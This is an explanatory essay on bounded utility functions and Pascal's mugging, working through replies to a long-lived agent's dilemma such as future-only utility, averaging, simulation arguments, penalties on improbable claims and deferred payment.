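The limits of human concepts matter less for the agent in the story than for a person today. After 4^^^^4 years, its mind may have grown enough to describe scales that no human could. If its utility function includes only the scales that a human chose, the new ones don't affect its utility. If the agent adds an eleventh scale worth 10 utils, it raises its ceiling from 100 to 110. Scaling all the weights down to bring the ceiling back to 100 would make no difference, because an agent's choices depend only on the ratios between differences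 in utility. An agent that would keep adding equal scales forever has no ceiling, and if it takes those future additions into account now, the original Pascal's mugging works on it again.

### A remote chance of TREE(100) years

Benya also pointed out a drawback of giving weight to very long lives. Suppose the agent has lived 3^^^3 years, and the universe seems able to support at most 2^(3^^^3) years. This immense increase adds just one level to the tower of 7.6 trillion threes that makes up 3^^^3. If the 10 utils between a googolplex years and 3^^^3 years are spread evenly over the levels, each level is worth about 1.3 × 10^(−12) util, while living TREE(100) years would add 20 utils. The agent will therefore care more about a chance of TREE(100) years than about all the extra years the known universe can support, if that chance is better than about 1 in 15 trillion.

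This happens even without a mugger. Giving weight to lives that the agent knows no way to reach keeps it far from the bound, but also makes it care about improbable ways of reaching them. Benya expected the agent to spend its resources pursuing them.

### Measuring a life against what was possible

Shulman was also tempted to give weight to relative achievements. An agent might value its share of the life-years that the actual laws of physics allow, or living as long as some proportion of its generation.

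Measuring utility as a share of what the universe can offer also gives an agent a reason to refuse some ruinous bets. Suppose a bet pays you a dollar if the universe can support more than TREE(100) years and costs you everything you own if it ends before a googolplex years. If the value of a life grows without limit, the dollar's tiny contribution to a vast future can outweigh ruin in a shorter one. Someone who counts shares can refuse, because ruin would take away a large share of what the shorter-lived universe could offer them.

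Suppose that 50 of the agent's 100 utils depend on its share of the attainable years. Benya's agent has had 4^^^^4 years out of a possible TREE(100), so its share is practically zero and it can still gain nearly all of those 50 utils. If keeping five dollars appreciably improves its chance of living out the rest, it can refuse the mugger. This protection ends once the agent has had almost all the years that its universe allows, so relative measures also only postpone the mugging. The mugger can also choose how to describe the world outside the simulation. If he says that it supports exactly a googol years, the extension he offers raises the agent's share from one part in 10^91 to the whole, which is worth the full 50 utils.

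It is also hard to say which years are attainable. If a universe's laws and starting state fix everything that happens in it, the agent could only have had its actual life, so its share is always 100%. To get another answer, one has to decide which alternatives count as open. Altruists who share a goal but differ in power face a similar problem. They would measure their success against different totals, so they might come into conflict.

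### Averaging over the whole universe

Another commenter on Benya's post suggested making the value of a life depend on the size of the universe. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by their average welfare. In the commenter's version, the average covers every place where a moment of experience could occur, whether or not one does. When the agent learns that its universe can support TREE(100) steps of computation, its past 4^^^^4 years become a negligible part of the whole, so nearly all the value the universe could contain still lies ahead.

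This blocks the mugging as Benya describes it. If the world outside the simulation can also support TREE(100) years, a googol years are a negligible share of them, and the mugger's extension is worth almost nothing instead of 19 utils. To make it worth more, he would have to claim that the outside world is so small that a googol years would fill much of it. The agent would then compare his story with the chance that five dollars will help to fill the large universe it seems to live in. But if that universe is already nearly full, there is little value left to gain there, and the mugger regains his advantage.

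The commenter had in mind a particular way of averaging, Wei Dai's UDASSA (short for "Universal Distribution" and "Absolute Self-Selection Assumption"). Under UDASSA, you treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all possible ones, with simpler moments more likely. A moment gets less weight the longer the shortest program that picks it out, as hypotheses do under the Solomonoff prior. Such a program typically describes a world and then a location in it. The value of a world is then the sum, over all moments, of each moment's goodness multiplied by its weight. Because the weights add up to 1, this sum is bounded as long as no single moment can be arbitrarily good.

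But UDASSA does not weight all times equally. A randomly chosen late moment generally takes more bits to locate than an early one. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to specify the stretch of time between 4^^^^4 and TREE(100) years than the stretch before it. The whole future then has about a millionth of the past's weight, and if the past was perfect, the agent has only about 0.0001 util left to gain out of 100. That is far more than 10^(−30), but far short of the undiminished future the commenter promised. Because UDASSA's weights have a finite sum, the weight left for the future still shrinks toward zero as time passes.

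The commenter suspected that the proposal might have some other wacky consequences. A LessWrong contributor has described one that follows from weighting experiences by their simplicity. In this example, Felix is whoever has the simplest possible moment of experience that includes a wish. Felix might have more weight than all of humanity, and on this view we should then sacrifice ourselves if Felix wants us to.

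Benya objected to averaging itself. If physics allows people to influence the size of their universe, they might choose a small one because they would have a better chance of filling it with people having fun. Benya would rather have a universe of size googolplex in which 10^15 people lead fulfilling lives than one of size googol in which 10^12 do. The larger universe has a thousand times as many of these people, but they fill a far smaller fraction of it, so averaging favours the smaller universe.

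On a milder view, a universe's size matters a little. In another discussion, a participant compared a universe of size 10^20 with an equally simple one of size 10^30 and found it implausible to care ten billion times as much about what happens in the larger one. Caring twice as much, or barely more at all, seemed more plausible. This view implies that each life matters less in a larger universe, though it need not favour small universes. A mugger can still exploit this by telling the agent that the world outside its simulation is small.

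## Should years already lived affect the choice?

Even if utility is spread over many scales, the agent's past still uses up part of its 100 utils. One of the first commenters on Benya's post proposed a function that counts only future events, so that the agent has 100 utils at stake however long it has lived. The commenter admitted that this looked like an ugly hack. But there is a good reason to count only future events, because the agent can't change how long it has already lived, and it seems odd for those years to determine how much it cares about keeping five dollars.

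### What future-only utility does to the mugger's offer

Suppose the function on which each century closes half of the remaining gap to 100 applies only to the years still to come. An agent is 9,900 years old and expects to live one more century, and five dollars would buy it an extra 91 seconds. The mugger again claims that the agent is really a hundred years old and about to die, and that five dollars will buy it another century. Payment is again certain to work, and simulated dollars are worthless.

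| | Lifetime utility | Future-only utility |
|---|---|---|
| Value of five dollars if the past is real | 1.6 × 10^(−36) util | 0.000001 util |
| Value of the extra century if the story is true | 25 utils | 50 utils |
| Credence above which the agent pays | 6 × 10^(−38) | 2 × 10^(−8) |

If utility counts only future years, the mugger's offer is worth twice as much as it is when years already lived also count, but the agent loses about 6 × 10^29 times as much utility by paying a liar. The agent should therefore pay only if the probability that the mugger is telling the truth exceeds 1 in 50 million, the same threshold as for an ordinary agent with a hundred years to live.

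Ignoring years already lived protects an agent only if its future is short or doubtful. If the agent could count on another ten thousand years, an extra 91 seconds at the end of them would again be worth about 1.6 × 10^(−36) util. A mugger could then lie about the future instead of the past, by saying that the agent will die tonight unless it pays. If Benya's agent is confident of living another 4^^^^4 years, it is near the bound even if only future years count toward its utility.

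Ignoring the years already lived also conflicts with one reason for bounding utility. Shulman argued that later years are worth less because a mind eventually repeats itself. If so, the years already lived have to count, because the later years repeat them.

People also care about how things came about. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion said they would be very dissatisfied to learn that judges had decided cases by flipping coins, even if every verdict happened to be correct. A utility function that depends only on the future cannot express this preference, because it gives the same utility to any two pasts followed by the same future.

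### The charge of procrastination

Another commenter objected that an agent with future-only utility would dump toxic waste in its own house as long as it only got sick far in the future. Suppose the next fifty healthy years are worth 90 of the 100 utils. That leaves 10 utils for everything afterwards, so a healthy day fifty years from now is worth only a tenth as much as one today. To have one free day this year, the agent would accept ten days of illness, prison or boring work fifty years later. Because the function resets, the agent will postpone its troubles again when those fifty years have passed.

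A reply pointed out that any discounting has this effect. Discounting means giving later years less weight than earlier ones, as every bounded function of lifespan eventually does. An old agent with lifetime utility might have only 0.1 util left to gain, 0.09 of it in the next fifty years. Like the resetting agent, it would still accept ten bad days later in exchange for one free day now. A tenfold fall over fifty years is about 4.7% a year, so both agents will keep postponing an unpleasant task as long as it grows by less than that each year.

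The critic accepted this for exponential discounting, the usual kind, in which the weight of a year falls by the same percentage with each year of delay. With other kinds, resetting does change behaviour. Suppose that a year t years ahead has weight 1/(1 + t)^2, and that the agent must do either one day of boring work in year 10 or a day and a half in year 11. Today these count as 1/121 and 1.5/144 of a day, and the first is smaller, so the agent plans to work in year 10. If its discount function has reset by then, working that year counts as a full day and waiting counts as only 1.5/4 = 0.375 of a day, so it waits. If the task keeps growing by half each year, the agent has the same reason to wait the next year. An agent that kept its original weights would have done the work in year 10.

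Benya's function is not exponential either. A newborn with this function values its second billion years of life at no more than 19 utils, the difference between living a billion years and living a googol years. If the function resets when the agent turns a billion, those same years are worth 80 utils.

### Would the agent keep a function that resets?

An agent that can foresee this change has a reason to prevent it, because its present goals would be better served if its future self still held them. One commenter argued that an agent able to modify itself would not keep a resetting function for long and would make its present goals permanent.

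At birth, an agent has no past, so future-only utility and lifetime utility are the same. A newborn that makes its utility function permanent therefore becomes an agent with lifetime utility, and after 4^^^^4 years it will be near the bound when the mugger arrives. If the agent waits until it is a billion years old, those first billion years are not counted, but all later years will still use up its 100 utils.

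Another commenter briefly defended resetting, arguing that the young agent knows its self 4^^^^4 years from now will not really be a billion years old. The agent can therefore foresee that the mugger will be lying, so it may want its later self to ignore him. Someone replied that the mugger might instead claim that only a billion of those years had been fun. The defender conceded that the argument works only if the earlier self has information that the later self lacks, and that changing the later self's utility function is an odd way to deal with that.

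This defence also fails in Benya's original story. The newborn doesn't know whether it will live 4^^^^4 years or find itself, at the age of a billion, in a simulation with false memories of having lived that long. A policy of paying would gain it 19 utils in the second case, if the mugger can deliver, and lose it less than ε in the first. The old agent compares the same amounts. The newborn will therefore want its later self to pay, unless it has a much lower credence in the second case than its later self will have.

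The argument from self-modification therefore applies to any agent that can rewrite its goals and whose preferences would change if its utility function reset. An agent that has an exponential utility function and knows its past has no such reason to rewrite its goals, because a reset leaves its preferences among future options unchanged.

### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers have long objected to theories that let unchangeable facts about the past determine what to do now. In population ethics, which studies how the value of a world depends on who lives in it, they have raised this objection against average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose a couple could have a child with a lifetime welfare of 50. The child would raise the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 40, but lower it if they average 60. To decide whether to have the child, the couple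 would therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, traces this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984.

Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, avoids the problem because a new life adds the same amount whatever happened in Egypt. But if utility is a bounded function of that total, a new life adds less utility the more welfare there has already been. Wilkinson (2022) argues more generally, in *In defense of fanaticism*, that anyone who refuses to let a tiny chance of a vast good outweigh a certain modest one must rank options in a way that depends on remote events their choices do not affect.

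Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a distant galaxy that we cannot influence. Suppose that the value of the universe cannot exceed 100 utils and that, with some small probability p, the distant galaxy holds so many good lives that the universe is within 10^(−20) util of this limit. Otherwise it is empty. We have two options:

- B creates some lives here with a probability of only p/10^12, and only if the distant galaxy is empty. These lives alone would be worth almost 100 utils.
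- C creates a trillion times as many lives here with probability p, but only if the distant galaxy is full.

Option C creates a trillion times as many lives as Option B, with a trillion times the probability, yet its expected gain is at most p × 10^(−20) util. Option B's expected gain is about p × 10^(−10) util, which makes it ten billion times better. Beckstead and Thomas find such conclusions hard to accept. They argue that it would be implausible to call greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty trivial just because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

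A common reply, the altruist's version of future-only utility, is to count only value in one's causal future, meaning the events one can still influence. Beckstead and Thomas cite a literature on the difficulties with this approach that goes back to C. D. Broad in 1914. They add that their objection doesn't depend on distance, since it can seem just as strange to let a choice depend on nearby goods that it doesn't affect. The years an agent has already lived are an example.

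Some kinds of dependence on the past seem more reasonable. Wilkinson mentions theories on which a person's welfare consists in having their desires satisfied. On such a theory, whether to light a candle in an ancient Roman general's tomb can depend on whether he wanted one there. Lighting the candle determines whether his wish comes true, whereas in the Egyptology objection nothing we do now changes how well the Egyptians' lives went.

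Giving up the bound does not remove all dependence on remote events. Separability is the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, used a variant of the St. Petersburg game to show that separability fails even for theories that accept every long shot with a large enough prize. Wilkinson gives a simpler version:

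- Project H flips a coin. On heads it plays the St. Petersburg game for lives instead of dollars, creating 2, 4, 8 or more. On tails it creates none.
- Project T uses the same coin and game but plays on tails and creates no lives on heads.

The two projects are equally good. Suppose the same coin and game have also determined the population of a distant galaxy, as in H. If we choose H, the total is zero half the time and otherwise 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. If we choose T, these larger totals have the same probabilities, but the total is 2 instead of zero in the other half of cases. T is now clearly better, although we cannot affect the distant galaxy.

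Wilkinson responds by requiring separability only when the background is statistically independent of the options. The background is not independent in the coin example, but the effects of our choices today normally have no correlation with what happened in ancient Egypt. He shows that even this weaker principle leads to accepting long shots. If the uncertainty about the background is spread widely enough, a long shot with the higher expected value is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the total above any given level, and sometimes more likely.

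Russell had already granted that restricted principles could rescue arguments of this sort. But he saw the situation as unstable, since plausible general principles count against accepting every long shot while restricted versions count in favour. He thought all the consistent views were very strange. The exchange weakens the Egyptology objection as a reason to prefer unbounded utility, because both sides have to accept some dependence on events they cannot affect. A bounded agent may still be worse off, since even a past it knows for certain can change its preferences, depending on the shape of its utility function.

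### Does everything just rescale?

The reader who returned to Benya's case in 2021 described a personal version of the Egyptology objection. A long-lived egoist with a bounded utility function cares only about its own happiness but does not know how long or how happy its past was, perhaps because of amnesia. It seemed absurd to the reader that the egoist should have to find out how happy it was as a child to know how good future happiness would be. The reader asked whether a suitable function would shrink all future gains and losses in the same proportion, and hoped it would.

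Exponential functions have this property. Consider

u(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/T)),

where t is the length of a happy life in years, e is about 2.718, and T sets how quickly extra years lose value. This function is an illustration and does not come from Benya's post. With T at about 144 years, it is the function on which each century closes half of the remaining gap. If the agent has already lived a years, a further s years add

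u(a + s) − u(a) = e^(−a/T) × 100(1 − e^(−s/T)).

The years already lived, a, appear only in the factor e^(−a/T), which multiplies every possible future gain and loss. This factor cancels when the agent compares two options, so an agent that knows it has lived 100T years makes the same choices as a newborn with the same options, whether its utility counts its whole lifetime or only its future.

Among smooth, increasing utility functions with a ceiling, only exponential ones give the same threshold credence for every known past. With the function 100t/(t + T), which also approaches 100, the threshold depends on the years already lived. After a years, the agent can gain at most another 100T/(a + T) utils, while a short extra stretch of d years is worth about 100Td/(a + T)^2 utils. Suppose the agent is about to die and can spend five dollars either on those d years or on a mugger's promise of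 an unlimited life. The threshold credence is the second value divided by the first, d/(a + T). For an agent that has lived 100T years, this is 1/101 of the threshold for a newborn, so the agent needs to know how long it has lived.

The exponential function also has a drawback. If a billion years are worth 80 utils, as on Benya's scale, two billion must be worth 96 and three billion 99.2. After about 46 billion years, the agent has less than 10^(−30) util left to gain, so it cannot give significant weight to the longer lifespans that Shulman wanted to include. To do so, it needs a function that lets even a known past affect its choices.

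Uncertainty about the past causes a further problem, even with an exponential utility function. Suppose the agent's past is either 100T or 1T years long. A given extension of its life is worth e^(−100) times as much as it would be to a newborn if the past is long, and e^(−1) times as much if it is short. The short past therefore gets e^99, or about 10^43, times more weight per unit of credence. Even if the agent is almost certain that its past is long, and has a credence of only 10^(−40) in the short past, the short past affects its choice about a thousand times as much.

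This need not change what the agent does. If each option has the same effects whichever past is real, the agent can average the two factors, and the average still cancels because it multiplies every gain and loss alike. The egoist with amnesia can plan its future without investigating its childhood, as long as what it can do now does not depend on that childhood.

The mugger's story does make the effects depend on the past, since five dollars buy a long extension if the past is short and only a little more life if it is long. Suppose the agent is about to die, and five dollars would buy it an extra millionth of T if its past is 100T years long, or an extension of T years from the mugger if its past is only T years long. It should then pay him at any credence above about 1.6 × 10^(−49). If it knew the length of its past and doubted only the mugger's powers, the threshold would be about 1.6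 × 10^(−6), whatever that length was. The two thresholds again differ by a factor of e^99.

A participant in the 2021 discussion gave much the same answer informally. They wrote that the scale of future utility does not affect an immortal's short-term decisions, but that it might if the immortal began to doubt that its past experiences were real.

The same reasoning applies to altruists. How well the ancient Egyptians lived doesn't affect how many people a donation helps today, so an altruist with an exponential function can ignore them. On other bounded functions, their welfare may still matter very little. The participant suggested that if the welfare of all ancient Egypt counts as one util, the ceiling might be above 10^100 utils. But a ceiling that high protects much less against ordinary muggers. If five dollars could do 10^(−12) util of good and a mugger could promise nearly 10^100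 utils, the altruist would pay him at a credence as low as about 10^(−112).

### Subtracting before averaging

The reader also wondered whether the agent could ignore its past by comparing options differently. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory subtracts the utility of one option from that of the other in each possible case, then averages the differences. Colyvan meant it for gambles with infinite expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas mention his "Petrograd" game, which always pays one util more than the St. Petersburg game. Both games have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expected utilities cannot rank them. Relative expectation theory ranks Petrograd higher because the average difference is one util.

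The reader hoped that subtraction would remove the utility of the past, which is the same whatever the agent chooses. It does, but ordinary expected utility already removes it. If case i has probability p_i and the two options would give utilities A_i and B_i, then

Σ p_i(A_i − B_i) = Σ p_i A_i − Σ p_i B_i

whenever both sums on the right are finite. With bounded utility they always are, so the two methods always agree. In Benya's case, with payment certain to work and simulated dollars worthless, the average difference is p × 19 − (1 − p)c, which gives the same payment condition as before. The subtraction comes too late to help, because the long past has already made c tiny.

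Subtracting years instead of utilities would give a different result. The agent would work out how many years an option adds, then apply the bounded function to those years alone. The reader realised they had been doing this. They had also worried that it would lead to inconsistent choices, and gave the example of a lottery in which many cheap tickets add up to one expensive ticket. The worry is justified if the agent applies the method to each ticket separately.

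Suppose a one-dollar ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 10T years of life, and a penny ticket has the same chance of winning T/10 years. All the tickets win or lose together. On the exponential function, a newborn with no other years to come values the dollar ticket at 0.0001 util and the penny ticket at about 0.0000095. If a dollar is worth 0.0002 util to it and a penny 0.000002, it refuses the dollar ticket and buys the penny ticket. If it ignores the tickets it already holds, it will keep buying penny tickets for the same reason until it has a hundred.

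The agent has now spent a dollar on a bundle equivalent to the dollar ticket it refused. The bundle as a whole is worth only about 50 cents to the agent, so it will sell the bundle for 60. It has lost 40 cents and can go through the same trades again. An agent that subtracts utilities counts the tickets it already holds and stops after sixteen, because a seventeenth would add less utility than a penny is worth. Future-only utility doesn't lead to this mistake, because the prizes on the tickets already held are still in the future, so they count.

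## Is the claim too improbable to act on?

Counting only future years does not help an agent that is confident of a very long future, because it is near the bound either way. Such an agent can still disbelieve the mugger. If its past is simulated, paying is worth (q1 − q0) × 19 utils, which the agent multiplies by p, its credence that the mugger is right about its past. The agent may think that a simulated past is wildly improbable, which makes p tiny, or that five dollars would do nothing to extend its life even if its past is simulated, which makes q1 − q0 zero.

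### What simulation arguments establish

Some philosophers think there is a fair chance that people today are living in a computer simulation. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument starts from ordinary beliefs about the world. An advanced civilization could run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. If many civilizations did so, simulated people would far outnumber everyone else, and it would be odd for us to feel sure that we weren't simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: hardly any civilizations become that advanced, hardly any advanced ones run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated.

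Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends a conclusion of the same form: we should be highly confident that either we are simulated or the ratio of simulated to non-simulated beings of certain types is not high. People who think such simulations are rare can accept this and still believe they are not in one, but those who think simulations may be common end up with a substantial credence that they are simulated. The philosopher David Chalmers puts that chance above a quarter.

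Benya's agent can't simply use that figure, because simulated people should raise your credence that you are simulated only if their experiences could be yours. Suppose you wake in a white room with the number 3 written on your hand. You read on a sign you trust that Bob has made nine simulated people and one real one, put each in a room like yours, and given each a random number. A credence of 90% that you are simulated seems about right. Now suppose you also read that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles. You look down, see human arms, and conclude that you are the real one.

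Simulations of twenty-first-century people are therefore irrelevant to an agent that remembers 4^^^^4 years. The argument works only if many simulated people remember an immense past. A universe with room for TREE(100) years has room for far more short-lived people with false memories of 4^^^^4 years than for people who really live that long. But somebody would have to want to create these short-lived people. Historians might simulate their ancestors to study them, but it is hard to see who would want to produce false memories of endless fun.

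Carlsmith prefers versions of the argument that make no empirical assumptions, for example about how much computing power advanced civilizations have. One such version starts from what it is reasonable to believe before looking at the evidence. If you find your picture of the world plausible, you should also give some weight to similarly structured worlds in which someone with exactly your observations is simulated. This version is easier to apply to the agent, because the agent's own world need not contain any simulated ancients. But there is no agreed way to decide which worlds are similar enough or how much weight each deserves.

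Even an agent certain that it was simulated could have a low p, because the mugger's claim also requires that the agent's long past is a false memory and that its real life is ending at a billion years. Suppose the agent gives a one-in-three chance to being simulated, a one-in-a-thousand chance to its long past being a false memory if it is simulated, and a one-in-a-million chance to being a billion years old and about to die if both are true. Then p is about 3 × 10^(−10). If paying is certain to work and wasting five dollars loses the agent 10^(−30) util, this is still far above the threshold of 5 × 10^(−32).

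### Could the agent's memory settle its age?

A record that counts up to N years needs about log₂ N bits. Thirty bits are enough for a billion years and 333 for a googol, but a googolplex needs about 3 × 10^100 bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For 4^^^^4 years, even the number of bits is too large to write out. The agent might own such a record, since its universe is much larger than ours. But if the agent is really only a billion years old, it has had at most a billion years to read the record, and the simulators only had to forge the parts it looked at. They could also have given it a false memory of reading the rest.

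A mind of fixed size has to forget most of such a long life. The agent has only a limited stock of memories and a short statement of its age, and someone with a false past could have exactly the same. The agent can't tell the two histories apart from its observations, so its credence depends on the prior probability of each.

In the 2021 discussion of bounded utility, one participant argued that an immortal's long experience counts against a mugger who threatens a whole universe. The immortal has known a universe of perhaps 10^100 lives, and none of those people had powers like those the mugger claims, so the participant put the chance that this stranger has them below 10^(−120). This is a good reply to a mugger who concedes that the past is real, but Benya's mugger claims that those lives never happened, so the agent can't use them as evidence against him without first assuming that he is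 wrong.

There is also a limit to how low the credence can reasonably go. A reader of Benya's post estimated that an exabyte, about 8 × 10^18 bits, would describe a human body. Another counted some 4 × 10^28 protons and neutrons and allowed about 360 bits for the position of each, or roughly 10^31 bits in total. Under the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis that specifies the agent's present state, false memories included, then has a probability of very roughly 2^(−10^31), however long the agent seems to have lived.

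The value of five dollars depends on the agent's age. If each century closes half of the remaining gap to 100, five dollars is worth less than 2^(−10^32) util after about 10^34 years. That leaves enough bits to describe the mugger and his machine as well as the agent's memories. If he tells the agent that it is really a hundred years old, even this very low credence is enough to make it pay. An agent whose mind kept growing could avoid this result, because its memories would take more and more bits to forge.

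### Hanson's penalty on claims to affect many people

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original mugging, the economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason for disbelief. Outcomes in which vast numbers of people are hurt might have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. Others turned this into a rule about prior probabilities. If one person decides the fate of 3^^^^3 others who have no such power over anyone, only about one person in 3^^^^3 has that power. Your prior probability of being that person should therefore be about one in 3^^^^3. This probability shrinks as fast as the number of victims grows, so the two cancel out.

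Yudkowsky objected in *Pascal's Muggle* that someone who applied this rule would have to reject any theory on which we can affect vastly many people, even if the evidence for it looked overwhelming. A commenter on Benya's post pointed out that the penalty works only if the agent is completely certain how to reason from its place among observers. If the agent gives even a 1% chance to a view on which no penalty applies, it multiplies that 1% by the full 3^^^^3.

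Benya's mugger avoids the penalty in its usual form because he offers the agent power only over its own life, and everyone can do something to lengthen or shorten their own life. The agent could extend the rule from people to years, reasoning that only one year in a googol can be the year on which all the others depend. That would multiply its credence in the mugger's claim by 10^(−100), which is enough to defeat the mugger if wasting five dollars reduces the agent's utility by 10^(−30).

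He could respond by promising less. If the 19 utils between a billion years and a googol are spread evenly over the 91 factors of ten that separate them, doubling a life of a billion years is worth about 0.06 util. The penalty for a billion extra years is only about one in a billion. If the agent gives the rest of his story a credence of 10^(−16), the expected gain is

0.06 × 10^(−9) × 10^(−16) = 6 × 10^(−27) util,

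which is still 6,000 times what the agent loses by paying a liar. A penalty that grows with the size of the promise does little against a mugger who can succeed with a small one.

### Would paying help?

A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (a post seeking a principled way to disregard very unlikely events) suggested, as a rule of thumb for such doubts, that nobody should trust their senses with more than 1 − 10^(−10) confidence. The commenter reasoned that, of the roughly ten billion people alive, at least one is surely having experiences completely disconnected from reality, and nobody can be sure of not being that person. Another commenter replied that the main reason to disregard undetectable insanity is that you could not predict which choices would be good for you if you had it, rather than that it is improbable. This reason would hold however probable the insanity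 was.

The same can be true of an agent in a simulation. With p at 10^(−16), c at 10^(−30) util and simulated dollars worthless, the agent should pay if q1 − q0 is more than about 5 × 10^(−16). In practice, the decision depends on whether paying makes the extension more likely (q1 > q0) or less likely (q1 < q0).

Hiller and Hasan (2023) raise this issue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, which continues Bostrom's dialogue. A stranger asks what would happen if Pascal refused the mugger. One of the mugger's friends might then give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal thinks it no less likely than the mugger's own promise.

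The stranger concludes that, in general, you may disregard a remote possibility someone points out on one side of a choice if you had overlooked an equally probable and equally valuable possibility on the other side. The rule does not apply to every small probability. Pascal still counts the slight harm his car's emissions may do, because a drive is more likely to make the world worse than better.

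The overlooked possibilities all raise q0 for Benya's agent. Simulators might reward people who guard their money, or extend everyone's life regardless. If these possibilities exactly balance the chance that the mugger will keep his promise, the agent gains nothing by paying and should keep its five dollars. This balance is also easier to define than in Pascal's case, because the agent's rewards can't exceed 20 utils and the totals on both sides are therefore finite, whereas Pascal's possible rewards have no upper limit and his totals may not converge.

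But q1 and q0 would have to be almost exactly equal, because a difference of one part in a quadrillion is enough to make paying worthwhile. The agent has some reason to think they differ, since the mugger has told it what he will do and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Treating them as equal might be justified if the agent were completely ignorant.

Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's request is evidence against his claim. A being that could grant quadrillions of happy days is unlikely to ask for a wallet, but ordinary swindlers often do, so by Bayes' theorem the request should lower Pascal's credence in the powers. If a being with such powers is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary person to ask for five dollars, a credence of 10^(−16) falls to about 10^(−19). For the agent near the bound, that is still far too high to justify refusing if payment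 is certain to work.

The point is more damaging when we consider what the mugger wants. If the dollars are simulated, a mugger outside the simulation can't spend them and could presumably create as many as he liked. He must have another purpose, perhaps to see how the agent responds, and it is hard to guess which response he would reward. The participant who gave the figure of 10^(−120) similarly remarked that the mugger would have to be both the most powerful person in the universe and one of its most incompetent extortionists. People would willingly pay far more than five dollars for other things he could do. Paying might also encourage more extortion.

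A mugger who really was outside the simulation could easily supply evidence, for example by making a hundred specific predictions about events inside it that all came true. That would be a good reason to think he had the powers he claimed, and some reason to take his terms seriously. If he offers no evidence, the agent has more reason to suspect that he is an ordinary liar or that the encounter is a test whose rules it doesn't know.

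Uncertainty about the sign would not let the agent forget the matter. Suppose paying is equally likely to raise or to lower the chance of an extension by one in a million. On average it gains nothing, so the agent should refuse. But finding out which is true would be worth

½ × 10^(−16) × 10^(−6) × 19 ≈ 10^(−21) util,

a billion times as much as the five dollars. An agent that rejects the mugger on these grounds may still spend a fortune studying what simulators want.

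### Better offers for the same five dollars

Another commenter on Benya's post treated the mugging as a question of opportunity cost. Many powerful beings might be willing to trade, and the agent should deal with whichever gives the best return. The mugger has not shown that his offer is the best. The agent might do better to invest its five dollars and have six to offer somebody else tomorrow.

A rival mugger can always win over an unbounded agent by naming a larger number. The most anyone can offer a billion-year-old with Benya's utility function is just under 20 utils, so the rival has to compete by being more believable. If his offer is twice as likely to work, it is worth about twice as much, and an agent with only five dollars should save them for him. This makes c′, the value of five dollars if the past is simulated, larger than zero. But competition limits what a mugger can get only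 when the agent is short of money. An agent with ten dollars can pay both muggers, and an agent 4^^^^4 years old probably has that much.

A rival might also offer a googol years on condition that the agent refuses the first mugger. The agent can't satisfy both, however rich it is. Since the reward is the same, it should do what the more believable one asks. If they are equally believable, it has no reason to pay.

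### Paying out of the promised years

The agent could also propose different terms. One commenter replied to the original mugger by accepting his offer of 4^^^^4 years of fun and asking to borrow five dollars from him. The commenter would pay 20% annual interest and repay the loan over almost 4^^^^4 years, with nothing due for the first century. A dollar a year in interest is trivial for someone with that much fun ahead, and a mugger who believed his own promise should be delighted to lend. The commenter called this a "reverse-mugging".

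Benya's agent could offer a thousand dollars, payable once it has left the simulation and confirmed that its life is longer. If the mugger is lying, the agent never has to pay. If he is telling the truth and wants money, he gets much more than he would by taking five dollars now. The agent could also test him by asking him to promise large compensation if the extension fails to arrive, which someone sure of his own powers should be willing to do.

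The mugger can refuse deferred payment, and in one reply he explains that the "matrix lords" he represents insist on five dollars now. The commenter who had proposed looking for the best return thought that an entity that turned down every reasonable form of payment would be much less credible. But a refusal protects an agent near the bound only if it is very strong evidence that the mugger is lying. If liars always refuse deferred payment and truthful muggers refuse it one time in a hundred, a refusal lowers the credence from 10^(−16) to 10^(−18). To bring it below 5 × 10^(−32), liars would have to be about two quadrillion times as likely to refuse as truthful muggers. A truthful mugger may also have a good reason to refuse, for example if the simulation is about to end and the agent will own nothing outside it.

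Benya replied that the real problem doesn't involve an intelligent mugger, because an agent that consistently maximizes expected utility can think of harebrained schemes by itself. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* made the same point by asking whether a few easily made statements change the probability of the threat much. If they don't, anyone who would pay the mugger could have thought of the threat and acted on it without him.

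An agent near its utility bound might burn five dollars in the hope that a simulator is watching and will be impressed. Without a mugger, the agent has nobody to question or offer a deferred payment to, but it also has no testimony that burning the money is more likely to help than keeping it. It would do better to choose a scheme with a clearer connection to the result, such as searching for flaws in the simulation. The agent may therefore refuse to pay the mugger and still spend the money on that search.

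### When the agent has no exact credence

A credence as precise as 10^(−16) in such a story may seem absurd. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, argues that precise probabilities represent ignorance badly and so produce some surprising conclusions. For example, the Doomsday argument derives a probable end date for humanity from very little information. He proposes imprecise probabilities instead. The agent knows just as little about how many people have false memories of an immense past, so it might give its credence as a range.

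Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries this by putting the probability that the mugger will keep any promise somewhere between just above zero and one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger asks for a definite lower limit above zero, but Pascal refuses because the mugger could then promise something less likely than whatever limit he named. He compares this to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player always wins. A bounded agent is in less danger from this tactic, since no promise is worth more than 20 utils to it.

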